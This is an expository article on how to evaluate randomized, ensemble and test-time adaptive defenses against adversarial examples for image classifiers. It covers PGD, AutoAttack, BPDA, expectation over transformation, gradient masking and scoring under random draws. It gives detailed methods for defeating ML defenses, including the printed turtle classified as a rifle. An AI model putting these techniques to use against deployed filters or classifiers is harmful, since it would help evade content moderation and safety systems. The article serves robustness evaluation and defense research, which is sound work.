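# Evaluating randomized, ensemble and test-time adaptive defenses against adversarial examples

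## What these defenses do and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that an attacker has changed slightly within a stated limit so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a neural network that correctly labels a picture of a king penguin, then labels it a chihuahua after changes that a viewer would not notice. Many defenses leave the network fixed once training ends. Others inject randomness when the network runs, combine several networks, or change the input or the network's weights during use. Researchers have often reported that these three families are far more robust than they are, largely because the standard ways of measuring robustness work badly on them.

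### Robust accuracy and its upper bound

Let f be a classifier that gives each class c a score, x an input and y its correct label. A perturbation δ succeeds if

argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Under the most common measure, the ℓ∞ norm, it limits the change to each pixel value separately. Under the ℓ2 norm, another common measure, it limits the overall size of the change. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, it is 4/255. Researchers pick budgets small enough that the correct label stays the same.

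Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The word "every" causes the difficulty. Computing this share exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, pointed out, so evaluators run an attack instead: a search for one perturbation that works. Suppose the attack causes errors on 400 of 1,000 images. Those 400 are settled. All anyone knows about the other 600 is that this particular search failed on them. True robust accuracy is therefore at most 60%, and a better search could push the figure down but never up. (A certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within some radius changes the prediction, bounds it from below.)

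A weak attack thus makes a defense look stronger than it is, sometimes by a wide margin. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran two versions of one attack on the same CIFAR-10 model with the same budget. The versions differed mainly in the loss, the quantity the attack tries to increase. One left the model with 89.48% accuracy and the other with 0.00%. The model's original publication had reported 31.4%.

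### The evaluator's tools

Most attacks are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker knows the defense and its weights, though not its future random draws. The basic one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a point near the original image, computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels, takes a small step that raises the loss, and projects the result back inside the budget:

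x_{k+1} = Proj(x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k, y))),

where α is the step size. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

The same paper set out what became the standard defense, adversarial training. Training ordinarily chooses weights θ that minimize the average loss. Mądry and colleagues minimized the average of the worst loss within the budget:

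min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

During training, PGD generates adversarial examples and the network learns to classify them correctly. This adversarial training is the usual baseline for new defenses, and it has held up against later attacks. When Croce and Hein attacked this work's CIFAR-10 model in 2020, its robust accuracy fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

PGD's result depends heavily on its step size, and its usual loss, cross-entropy, has a gradient that vanishes when the model is very confident. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein addressed the step size with APGD, which starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and restarts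 from the best point so far. They also introduced a loss that divides one difference between output scores by another, so that rescaling the scores has no effect.

AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's suite of four attacks: APGD with cross-entropy; APGD with the new loss; FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error; and Square Attack, which uses random search and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. They tested the suite on 49 deterministic models from published defenses. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in every case but one, where it came within 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded ten points in 13 cases, and in eight of those it exceeded thirty.

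In a transfer attack, an attacker without usable access to the target model computes adversarial examples on another model and tries them on the target. Transfer attacks are normally weaker than white-box attacks. For example, Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network kept 64% accuracy against transfer and other black-box attacks, but only 46% against the strongest white-box attacks.

That ordering sometimes reverses, which is a warning sign of gradient masking, where a defense makes its gradients useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) traced gradient masking to operations with no useful derivative, to randomness, and to very long computations in which gradients vanish or explode. They also listed its symptoms: attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, one-step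 attacks beat many-step attacks, random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, or an attack with an unlimited perturbation budget still fails on some images. Of nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 with claims of white-box robustness but no proof, seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

They handle missing derivatives with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defenses, turns each pixel value into a string of bits, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the bits jump from 0 to 1, the derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no useful gradient to follow. BPDA runs the real encoding when computing the network's output but replaces the jumps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate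 enough for the attack to work. At a perturbation budget of 0.031 (roughly 8/255), an encoded network trained without adversarial examples had 50% accuracy under the designers' own attack and 0% under BPDA. When a defense step only cleans up an image and returns something close to its input, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the step did nothing.

### Three families of defense

Xie and colleagues built a simple randomized defense. Before classification, it resizes a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then pads it with zeros at a random position to 331 by 331, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. The defense needs no retraining, and it lowered accuracy by between 0.7 and 2.7 percentage points on unaltered images that the networks had classified correctly. The intuition is that an attacker finely tunes a perturbation to a network, so shifting the image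 in a way nobody can predict should disrupt the attack.

One strong iterative attack cut an undefended network's accuracy to 0%, but accuracy on the same images was 96.9% once Xie and colleagues added the random layers. Combined with adversarial training, the method came second among 107 teams in a 2017 defense competition. The 96.9% result came from a transfer attack, because the attacker had computed the perturbations without the random layers. Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew of the layers and optimized against one or several fixed patterns. They considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns computationally impossible, but an attacker can instead average gradients over a sample of random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

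Ensemble defenses instead aim to make an attacker fool all the member networks at once. *Guardian of the Ensembles* (2021) argues that networks with similar decision boundaries tend to fall for the same adversarial example, so a designer should choose members whose boundaries differ. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes an ensemble in which a generalist network votes alongside specialists that each handle some of the classes.

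The simplest version averages the output probabilities of ten networks and picks the class with the highest average. Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2017) proposed this as a defense in its own right in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*. On CIFAR-10, using ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights raised accuracy on clean images from 79.8% to 84.5%, a benefit few defenses offer. Under an eight-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.02, a single network kept 11.9% accuracy. The ensemble kept 52.3% when the attack used one member's gradient and 68.3% when it used the average gradient of all ten.

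Attacking the whole ensemble should do more damage than attacking a tenth of it, but it left accuracy at 68.3%, compared with 52.3% for the smaller attack. Strauss and colleagues called this surprising and suggested that the members' gradients point toward different maxima and obstruct one another. If so, accuracy stayed at 68.3% because the attack's search got stuck. An attacker can choose whichever gradient works better, so the experiment supports a robust accuracy of at most 52.3%. The attack ran for only eight steps, and a longer search might lower that figure.

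The remaining family, test-time adaptive defenses, updates the model on the inputs it has to classify. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such method, called dent. For each batch of images, dent adjusts a small set of the network's parameters, along with a blur applied to the images, to make the predictions more confident. It needs no labels. An attack pushes inputs toward a decision boundary, and the update is meant to push predictions away from it. Wang and colleagues argued that this gives the defense a "last move advantage" because the update always follows the attack, so the attacker's gradient comes from a model that has since changed. Dent raised one adversarially trained model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.5% to 74.7%, and a variant that fits separate parameters to each image raised it to 82.3%.

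### Goodfellow's case for models that change

The broader argument for such defenses comes from *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019), which presents only a toy example and no system. Most work on adversarial examples assumes that test inputs are independent of one another, but Goodfellow considers an attacker who breaks this assumption. If a CIFAR-10 classifier errs on 2% of ordinary images, an attacker who can submit 10,000 inputs finds a mistake after about 50 attempts. Submitting that same image for the rest of the session brings the error rate to about 99.5%. Adversarial training does not help, because it does not lower the error rate on ordinary images and sometimes raises it.

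Fixed randomness does not help much either. If the true class is not the model's most probable answer for some input, the model gets that input wrong at least half the time, so an attacker needs only to find such an input and submit it repeatedly. Goodfellow called any fixed model, random or not, a "sitting duck". He reserved "moving target" for models that keep changing their decisions after deployment. His toy example memorizes every input it has seen and declines to classify repeats. He acknowledged that an attacker with a private copy of the model defeats it by collecting 10,000 different mistakes beforehand, and he doubted that changing decisions after deployment would be enough on its own.

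Dent falls short of what Goodfellow asked for. Its update is deterministic given the input, the model and any earlier updates, and its parameters reset after every batch, so the same batch gets the same answers each time. Adapting after the attacker has chosen an input also helps little if the attacker can predict the update, and an attacker with a copy of the system can do so by running the update on a candidate input. Wang and colleagues devised two attacks specific to dent. One computed perturbations against the static model (the fixed, deterministic classifier that remains when adaptation is switched off), and the other mixed adversarial and ordinary images in a batch. Neither attack optimized the perturbation through the update itself.

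### Why RobustBench leaves most of them out

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defenses by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls it the most widely used standardized benchmark in the field. Its software documentation, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a best robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, for a model published in 2024, compared with 0.00% for an ordinarily trained network.

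The leaderboard admits only models that generally have non-zero gradients, run without randomness, and contain no optimization loop. Croce and colleagues gave practical reasons for these restrictions in the 2020 paper. Without gradients, the evaluator must use weaker attacks or build a BPDA stand-in by hand for each defense. A random model may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, which changes the definition of robust accuracy, and its noisy gradients weaken standard attacks. EOT often helps but is not always enough. An optimization loop makes computing gradients very hard or extremely compute-intensive.

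The leaderboard's maintainers acknowledged that randomness can improve robustness, and the documentation exempts defenses with provable guarantees from the rules. They also accepted that the rules may bias the leaderboard and promised to relax them if a reliable standard test appears. A defense's absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence against it, since it means only that there is no trusted off-the-shelf attack to test it with.

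An automated test of robustness that works for every defense may be a long way off. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defenses, nearly all of which had been published with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the particular defense. It got around all thirteen, but no single strategy worked on every one, and it concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The widely cited checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) cannot serve as such a test either, since the paper warns that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation.

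### Where the families overlap

A plain vote among fixed networks doesn't break RobustBench's rules, and the leaderboard lists an ensemble of three networks at 51.56%. An ensemble that picks a member at random for each input does break them, because it is also a randomized defense. Random resizing can also be seen as this kind of ensemble, made up of 12,528 classifiers that share their weights, with one drawn for each image.

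Defenses that optimize during inference also overlap with the other kinds. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) divides them into those that adapt the model and those that purify the input, changing it before classification to remove an adversarial perturbation. One defense, Dent, does both. Three of the nine defenses the paper re-evaluates are also randomized, for instance by adding noise to the input. None of the nine significantly improved on static models.

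Slow classification and repeated random draws together make evaluation harder. One of the three defenses takes 407 times as long to classify an image as its static model does. An attack of 100 steps that averages 20 random draws at each step needs 2,000 gradient computations per image through that slower system.

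## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

An attack on a fixed classifier succeeds if the classifier mislabels the adversarial input once. A randomized defense can label the same input differently from run to run, so the evaluator has to decide before the attack how many tries the attacker gets and how much the attacker knows.

### One try or many

For each attacked image, let p be the probability that the defense labels it correctly, taken over the defense's random draws. The usual score is the average of p over the test images, which is the expected accuracy when the attacker submits each image once. The alternative counts an image as broken if the defense mislabels it at least once in k tries. If the random draws are independent across tries, an image survives all k with probability p^k, and the score is the average of p^k.

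An image that fools the defense 5% of the time barely affects the average, but if it is submitted 20 times, it fools the defense at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 100 tries, the probability is 99.4%.

The average also doesn't show how errors are spread across images. Suppose two defenses both score 90%, but one always misclassifies the same 10% of images, while the other misclassifies each image 10% of the time. If an attack gets 20 independent tries per image and succeeds when any of them causes an error, the first defense still scores 90%, but the second scores about 12%.

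Average accuracy suits a system that allows one try, such as a passport gate that sends anyone it rejects to an officer. It also suits cases where harm grows with the total number of errors. Repeated-try scoring suits cases where the attacker needs only one error and a failed try has little consequence, as when someone can keep uploading a banned picture until it gets past a filter. In those cases, the evaluator should set k to the number of tries the system permits.

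Defenders can try to keep that number low. Stateful defenses record past queries and reject new ones that resemble them, but as the title of *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) indicates, they do not limit it reliably. A defense can also store its answer for each image and return it when the same image is submitted again, but an attacker can still get a new random draw by changing one pixel.

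### Lucas and colleagues' case against randomness

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, advised designers to avoid randomness whenever possible. They considered an attacker who needs only one success and resubmits the same input until the model misclassifies it, a threat they called the "Nag Factor".

Their argument compares a random defense with a copy that always uses the same seed, the number that determines its random draws. On a single try, both have the same expected accuracy. Over N tries, the fixed copy repeats the same result, so its accuracy stays the same. The random defense must be right every time, so its accuracy falls to the average of p^N, where p is its chance of classifying a given image correctly on one try. Since p^N is never larger than p, randomness can't raise expected accuracy here.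 This holds on average but not for every image, because an unlucky seed can make the fixed copy always fail on an image that the random defense usually gets right.

Lucas and colleagues demonstrated the effect of repeated tries on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on the label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. At every size, including the 100 copies used in the published defense, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one as the number of tries grew. They used ordinary test images rather than optimized attacks to isolate the effect of repetition.

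An attacker who knows a fixed seed can predict the defense exactly, so Lucas and colleagues also ran PGD against random and fixed versions of three defenses. For smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once about five copies voted. Robustness was also nearly identical for the two versions of a defense that adds noise to an image and then nudges it to score higher on an energy-based model, a network that rates how plausible an image is.

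The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noise into images. DiffPure kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise but 67% with one fixed seed. Alternating between two seeds gave 83%, and alternating among three matched the fully random version. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness came from the denoising, not the randomness.

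Voting probably explains why smoothing lost nothing, since a majority over many random draws hardly depends on which draws were used. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a majority vote over enough random strings, all drawn in advance, very probably gives a deterministic classifier whose loss under attack is closely related to that of the randomized original. DiffPure uses a single draw for each prediction, so the theorem doesn't cover its one-seed version.

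Theoretical arguments also support randomness. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that for any deterministic defense, some random mixture of classifiers has better worst-case guarantees. Lucas and colleagues noted that fixing and revealing the seed invalidates smoothing's certificate, even though it didn't make PGD more effective in their tests.

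### What the attacker may know

A white-box attacker gets the code and the weights because both can leak and neither changes from one query to the next. In their re-evaluation of nine test-time defenses, Croce and colleagues withheld the state of the random number generator. (For defenses that learn from test inputs, it also matters whether the attacker controls whole batches or can obtain the updated model.)

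A defender can't easily hide that a system is random. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulates an attacker who submits each probe several times and discards those that get inconsistent answers, which raised the attack's success rate by 16.7%. But the defender can hide future draws if the generator is unpredictable and makes each draw after the attacker has committed to an input. Such draws are called private randomness, which a seed written into public code does not provide.

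Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured how much this secrecy is worth. They built a defense like DiffPure around a smaller diffusion model, in which randomness enters both when the defense adds noise and during the many steps that remove it. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, accuracy depended heavily on which draws the attacker knew:

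| Random draws known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| Noise drawn during removal | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

These results undercut what Lucas and colleagues concluded about DiffPure. Liu and colleagues also attacked DiffPure, averaging gradients over ten draws at each step, and measured 55.96% with fresh noise. The earlier 88% therefore came from a weak attack, and the 67% for the fixed version is also only an upper bound. Lucas and colleagues described the starting noise as DiffPure's only random component. If their fixed seed left the noise in the removal steps random, their "deterministic" version was still partly random.

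Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found a similar gap on CIFAR-10. When the defense used fresh random draws, accuracy was 71.9% under PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT, but it was 23.7% when the attack and test shared a seed. Accuracy was 77.4% when perturbations were computed for one seed and tested on another. They called the robustness that remains under a shared seed "bona fide" and attributed the rest to gradient masking.

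Some of the rest may be real, though. An attacker who knows the seed can tailor the perturbation δ to one draw r, while an attacker who doesn't must find a single δ that works across many draws. Let C(δ, r) be 1 if the defense answers correctly and 0 if it errs. Then

E_r[ min_δ C(δ, r) ] ≤ min_δ E_r[ C(δ, r) ].

The left side is the true robust accuracy when the attacker knows the seed, and the right side is the true robust accuracy when the seed is secret. The two can differ even if both attackers search perfectly, so a gap alone does not prove gradient masking.

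Liu and colleagues gave the attacker 128 known noise settings and perturbed images along the average gradient. The loss rose far less than when the attacker targeted one known setting, which suggests that no single perturbation works well against all of them. But they took only one gradient step, and a longer search might find a perturbation that works better across the settings. Since the real gap between attacking one known setting and attacking many at once is unsettled, an evaluator should report both scores and say which one assumes a secret seed.

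### Which images to attack, and how many

Evaluators don't need to attack an image that a fixed classifier already gets wrong, but a randomized defense may get the same image right on the next run. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) therefore attacked every test image, including those the defense had initially misclassified.

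Skipping those images could have inflated the measured robust accuracy. The defense, which combines predictions from noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, had 88.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, so it got about 11 of every 100 wrong on a given run. If an evaluator left those 11 unperturbed and the defense then got them right half the time, they would add five or six points to a robust accuracy that Zhang and colleagues put at only 10.9%. Counting them as permanently broken would instead understate accuracy under average scoring, since the defense may usually classify an image correctly even if it gets it wrong once.

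An attack that stops at the first wrong answer, as AutoAttack does, may have succeeded only because of one random draw in the defense, so the evaluator should score the final images again on new random draws. Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the images to disk and scoring them with a separate script that runs the original defense, which also detects perturbations that exceed the budget.

The number of images limits how precise the result is. If a test on n images gives robust accuracy a, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n). For a robust accuracy of 11%, this is about 3.1 percentage points with 100 images and 1.0 with 1,000. The 95% confidence interval is then roughly 5% to 17% with 100 images and 9% to 13% with 1,000.

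Repeating the test on the same images reduces only part of the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues ran each test ten times on 100 images and reported 10.9 ± 2.4%, where 2.4 is the standard deviation between runs. This standard deviation reflects the random draws but not the choice of images. Variances add, so if a single run has a total standard error of 3.1 points and the draws account for 2.4, the choice of images accounts for about 2.0, which more runs would not reduce. This precision is enough to reject the 61.8% that AutoAttack had measured for the defense, but not to rank two defenses a few points apart.

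### The baseline and the order of tests

A defense's robust accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of the static model alone. Four of the nine defenses that Croce and colleagues examined scored below their static models. One of these kept 61.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 63.0% for its static model. Standard attacks work properly and run quickly on a static model, so its score is usually the most trustworthy number in the evaluation.

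We can start there and add the complications one at a time, using one of the nine defenses as an example. This randomized defense takes 407 times as long as its static model. It alters each image over 40 optimization steps, using randomly chosen transformations, before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier.

1. **Attack the static model.** APGD left the classifier with 59.4% accuracy.

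2. **Transfer the results to the full defense.** Accuracy was 67.0% with images from AutoAttack and 63.9% with images from APGD. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, so most of the images it passed on were clean. The evaluator should instead transfer the perturbation with the highest loss, even if it did not fool the static model. Neither figure shows a benefit from the defense, because these attacks were not designed against it. Croce and colleagues also recommend trying attacks that need no gradients at this stage.

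3. **Fix the seed and attack again.** With BPDA to get past the optimization steps, accuracy fell to 56.4%. Fixing the seed removes noise from the gradients and makes other checks possible. Lucas and colleagues, for example, search a grid of points in a slice of one to six dimensions around each image and compare the result with PGD in the same slice. On an undefended network, a single PGD run broke 92% of the images that any of their methods could break. On k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defense known to mask gradients, it broke 63%, while the grid search broke 95%.

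4. **Attack the whole defense with fresh draws.** Using BPDA and averaging over 16 draws at each step, Croce and colleagues measured 58.4%. Perfect attacks could never do better against a secret seed than against a known one, so if this figure had come out well below the 56.4%, the fixed-seed attack would have needed more work.

Croce and colleagues concluded that the defense weakens its static model, since accuracy drops from 59.4% to 58.4%. Even on 1,000 images, the standard error at that accuracy would be about 1.6 points, so the result is better evidence that the defense doesn't help much than that it does harm.

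## Estimating gradients when the defense is random

A randomized defense runs a slightly different classifier each time, so its gradient changes too. If PGD follows the gradient from a single run, it raises the loss of a classifier that the defense may never use again. Expectation over transformation (EOT) instead averages the gradient over many random draws.

### The averaged gradient

Let r be the defense's random draw and f_r the classifier that results from it. For random resizing and padding, r is the image's new size and its position in the frame. The attacker can't know which r the defense will use, so EOT looks for the perturbation with the highest expected loss:

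max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} J(δ), where J(δ) = E_r[ L(f_r(x + δ), y) ].

As long as the input doesn't affect how likely each draw is, the gradient of this expected loss equals the expected gradient. The attacker can estimate it from n draws:

∇J(δ) = E_r[ ∇L(f_r(x + δ), y) ] ≈ (1/n) Σ_i ∇L(f_{r_i}(x + δ), y).

PGD with EOT works as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Make n new random draws.
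3. For each draw, run the whole defense on the perturbed image and compute the gradient of the loss, using BPDA for any step without a useful derivative.
4. Average the n gradients.
5. Take a step in the direction of the average's sign and project the result back inside the budget.
6. Repeat from step 2, and at the end score the image on draws that the attack never used.

With n = 1, this is ordinary PGD. If the defense picks from a few options, the attacker can compute the gradient for each option and sum them, weighted by the options' probabilities, which gives the exact expected gradient without sampling.

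### How averaging reduces noise

Each of the n gradients has mean ∇J, so their average is an unbiased estimate of ∇J for any n, even 1. If one coordinate of the gradient has variance σ² across draws, that coordinate of the average of n independent draws has variance nσ²/n² = σ²/n. Its standard deviation is σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. Suppose a coordinate's gradient estimate has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. The average of n independent estimates is roughly normal, so its sign is right with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If a fraction q of the signs are right and all coordinates have the same mean magnitude, a small step achieves a fraction 2q − 1 of the loss increase that perfect signs would give.

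| Samples per step | Sign is right | Share of the possible loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 | 62% | 25% |
| 20 | 67% | 35% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
| 400 | 98% | 95% |

The number of samples an attacker needs grows with the square of the ratio of σ to the mean. A defense that doubles σ and leaves the mean unchanged therefore quadruples the number of samples needed, even if it removes no adversarial examples.

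### Many noisy steps in place of averaging

PGD takes many steps, so some of the noise cancels out. With one sample per step, the coordinate in the example moves the right way 54% of the time. After 100 steps it has made, on average, eight more right moves than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of about ten. It ends up on the right side about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. A single step that averages 100 samples needs the same number of gradient computations and moves the coordinate the right way 84% of the time. Single-sample steps do slightly worse because taking the sign after every sample discards the size of each gradient.

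The budget makes this substitute less effective. If each step is a quarter of the budget, the coordinate reaches its limit after four net moves in one direction, and projection discards any further movement that way. In the long run, the coordinate is on the correct side of its original value only 62% of the time and on the wrong side 28% of the time. Smaller steps avoid the limit, but 100 steps, each a hundredth of the budget, move the coordinate only 8% of the permitted distance on average. The attacker then needs many more steps, and the gradient may change as the image does. Still, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues report in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* that longer attacks with smaller steps often work without EOT.

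Noise can also interfere with APGD, which uses the measured loss to decide when to halve its step size. If that loss fluctuates mostly because of new random draws, the attack may shrink its steps long before it has finished searching.

Restarting the attack is a poor substitute for averaging gradients, because each new run discards the progress of the last. Tramèr and colleagues advised evaluators to average the gradient over n queries, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), instead of pooling the results of n failed attacks. However, they defeated one random defense without EOT.

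### Matching the loss to the decision rule

EOT as defined above averages the losses from separate draws. An attacker can also average the defense's output probabilities first and then compute one loss. If p_r is the probability that the defense gives the correct label on draw r, the two versions with cross-entropy are:

- average of the losses: E_r[ −log p_r ]
- loss of the averaged outputs: −log E_r[ p_r ]

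The average of the losses and the loss of the averaged probability can favor different perturbations. Suppose three draws assign the correct label probabilities of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.01. The third draw is already misclassified, but if the attacker lowers its probability to 0.0001, the average of the losses doubles, from 1.55 to 3.08. The averaged probability falls only from 66% to 65%, so a defense that averages its outputs still answers correctly.

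The loss of the averaged outputs avoids this. Its gradient is a weighted average of the same individual gradients, in which draw i has weight p_i / Σ_j p_j, so draws that the attack has already fooled count for little. (Its estimate from a finite sample is slightly biased, because of the logarithm, but the bias shrinks as n grows.)

The right loss depends on how the defense reaches its answer. If it makes one random draw per prediction, the natural target is the average of the losses over draws. If it averages probabilities over several draws, the attacker should use the loss of the averaged probabilities. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) averaged probabilities in their own defense and noted that most earlier work took a majority vote on the labels. Neither loss matches a majority vote exactly. The attacker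 needs a wrong label to win the most votes, so a better fit is a loss that treats draws separately but stops rewarding those already fooled.

The same defense may use different prediction rules in different settings. Xie and colleagues used a single resizing and padding pattern per prediction in their experiments, but averaged predictions over 30 patterns in their competition entry.

The number of draws also matters when scoring a defense that averages its outputs. *Stochastic Security* (2020) treats the average over infinitely many draws as the true classifier and notes that evaluators usually approximate it with 10 to 30. Some borderline images are misclassified with about 10 draws but consistently classified correctly with about 150. An attack judged successful after 10 draws may therefore have fooled only the approximation, which would make the defense look weaker than it is.

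### EOT's origin in physical objects

EOT began as a way to fool classifiers from many viewpoints. Adversarial images often stop working when a camera sees them from another angle or in different light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, treated these changes as random transformations t and looked for an image x' that would work across them:

max_{x'} E_t[ log P(target | t(x')) − λ · d(t(x'), t(x)) ].

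Here the target is a wrong class that the attacker chose, d measures how different the original and altered versions look after the transformation, and λ is the weight on that difference. The method draws new transformations at every step.

In "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples", Athalye et al. altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier assigned them to the target class 96.4% of the time. For three-dimensional objects, they optimized the surface pattern over batches of 40 rendered views. Rendering took a lot of computation, so they reused up to 80% of each batch at the next step.

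They then printed a turtle and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. A printed baseball designed to be classified as espresso was labeled that way in 59 of 100 photographs.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues also noted that the method generally needs a larger perturbation to work across a wider range of transformations. At the extreme, no perturbation can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. Defenders can't go that far because the classifier still has to recognize the image. The paper concluded that defenses based on randomly transforming the input are not secure.

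### The 2018 attacks on random defenses

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT against several published defenses. One was stochastic activation pruning (SAP), which Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues presented in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018). In each layer of a trained network, SAP randomly selects neuron outputs to keep, favoring large ones. It sets the rest to zero and scales up the ones it keeps to compensate.

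On CIFAR-10, SAP lowered clean accuracy from 89.8% to 83.3%. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, it kept 76.7% accuracy under an iterative attack, compared with 31.0% for the static model. The attack averaged ten draws per step but took only four steps. Perturbations computed on the static model cut SAP's accuracy further, to 50.8%, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues noticed this and attributed it to the noise and computation involved in attacking a random model. They also tried up to 1,000 draws, but only in a single-step attack.

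Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also averaged ten draws, but ran their attacks for at least 100 steps. They also fixed a numerical fault in which SAP's scaling sometimes divides by numbers close to zero, making gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015, just under 4/255, and to 0% at 0.031. They wrote that SAP's designers had tested only single-step attacks, but the published SAP paper includes the four-step attack. Since the number of draws was the same, the extra steps and the fix probably explain most of the difference.

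The ten-draw average was a biased estimate of the gradient. The probability that SAP keeps an output depends on the output's size, which depends on the image, so changing the input changes how likely each draw is. The exact gradient therefore has a second term, E_r[ L · ∇log P(r | x + δ) ], which ordinary backpropagation leaves out. Averaging over more draws would not have removed this bias, but the attack succeeded despite it.

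Random resizing and padding failed for a different reason. Xie and colleagues' strongest test optimized perturbations against 21 fixed patterns, made from five image sizes and up to five positions. On one network, an iterative attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% on those patterns but only to 62.9% on new random ones, so the perturbations had overfitted to the fixed patterns. A crude single-step attack reduced accuracy on new random patterns to 32.8%, the lowest for that network.

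With EOT, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, using a perturbation budget of 0.031, smaller than the single-step attack's budget of about 0.039. They counted an image as broken only if the defense misclassified it ten times out of ten. Because the attack drew new patterns at each step, it didn't need to cover all 12,528. A perturbation that works on a large, changing sample tends to work on similar patterns that the attack never tried.

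The same paper combined EOT with BPDA against random defenses that also lack useful derivatives. One drops pixels and fills them back in, and another rebuilds the image from patches of clean photographs. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest of these defenses.

### Choosing the number of samples

The right value of n depends on the defense, so evaluators usually repeat the attack with more samples, for instance 1, 5, 20 and 100, until accuracy stops falling. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke SAP with 10 samples, but accuracy for the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense leveled off only at about 100.

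The design of some defenses should increase the number of samples EOT needs. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) trained a set of small image filters so that the gradients through different filters point in different directions. They argued that this makes a defense robust without masking its gradients. But it also makes the mean gradient small relative to the spread, so EOT needs many samples to estimate it. An attack that uses too few could make such a defense look stronger than it is.

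An evaluator can also measure the noise by computing two independent n-sample gradients for the same image and counting how often their signs agree. In the earlier example, the signs would agree 50% of the time with one sample, 73% with 100 and 96% with 400. Agreement near 50% means the attack is moving almost at random.

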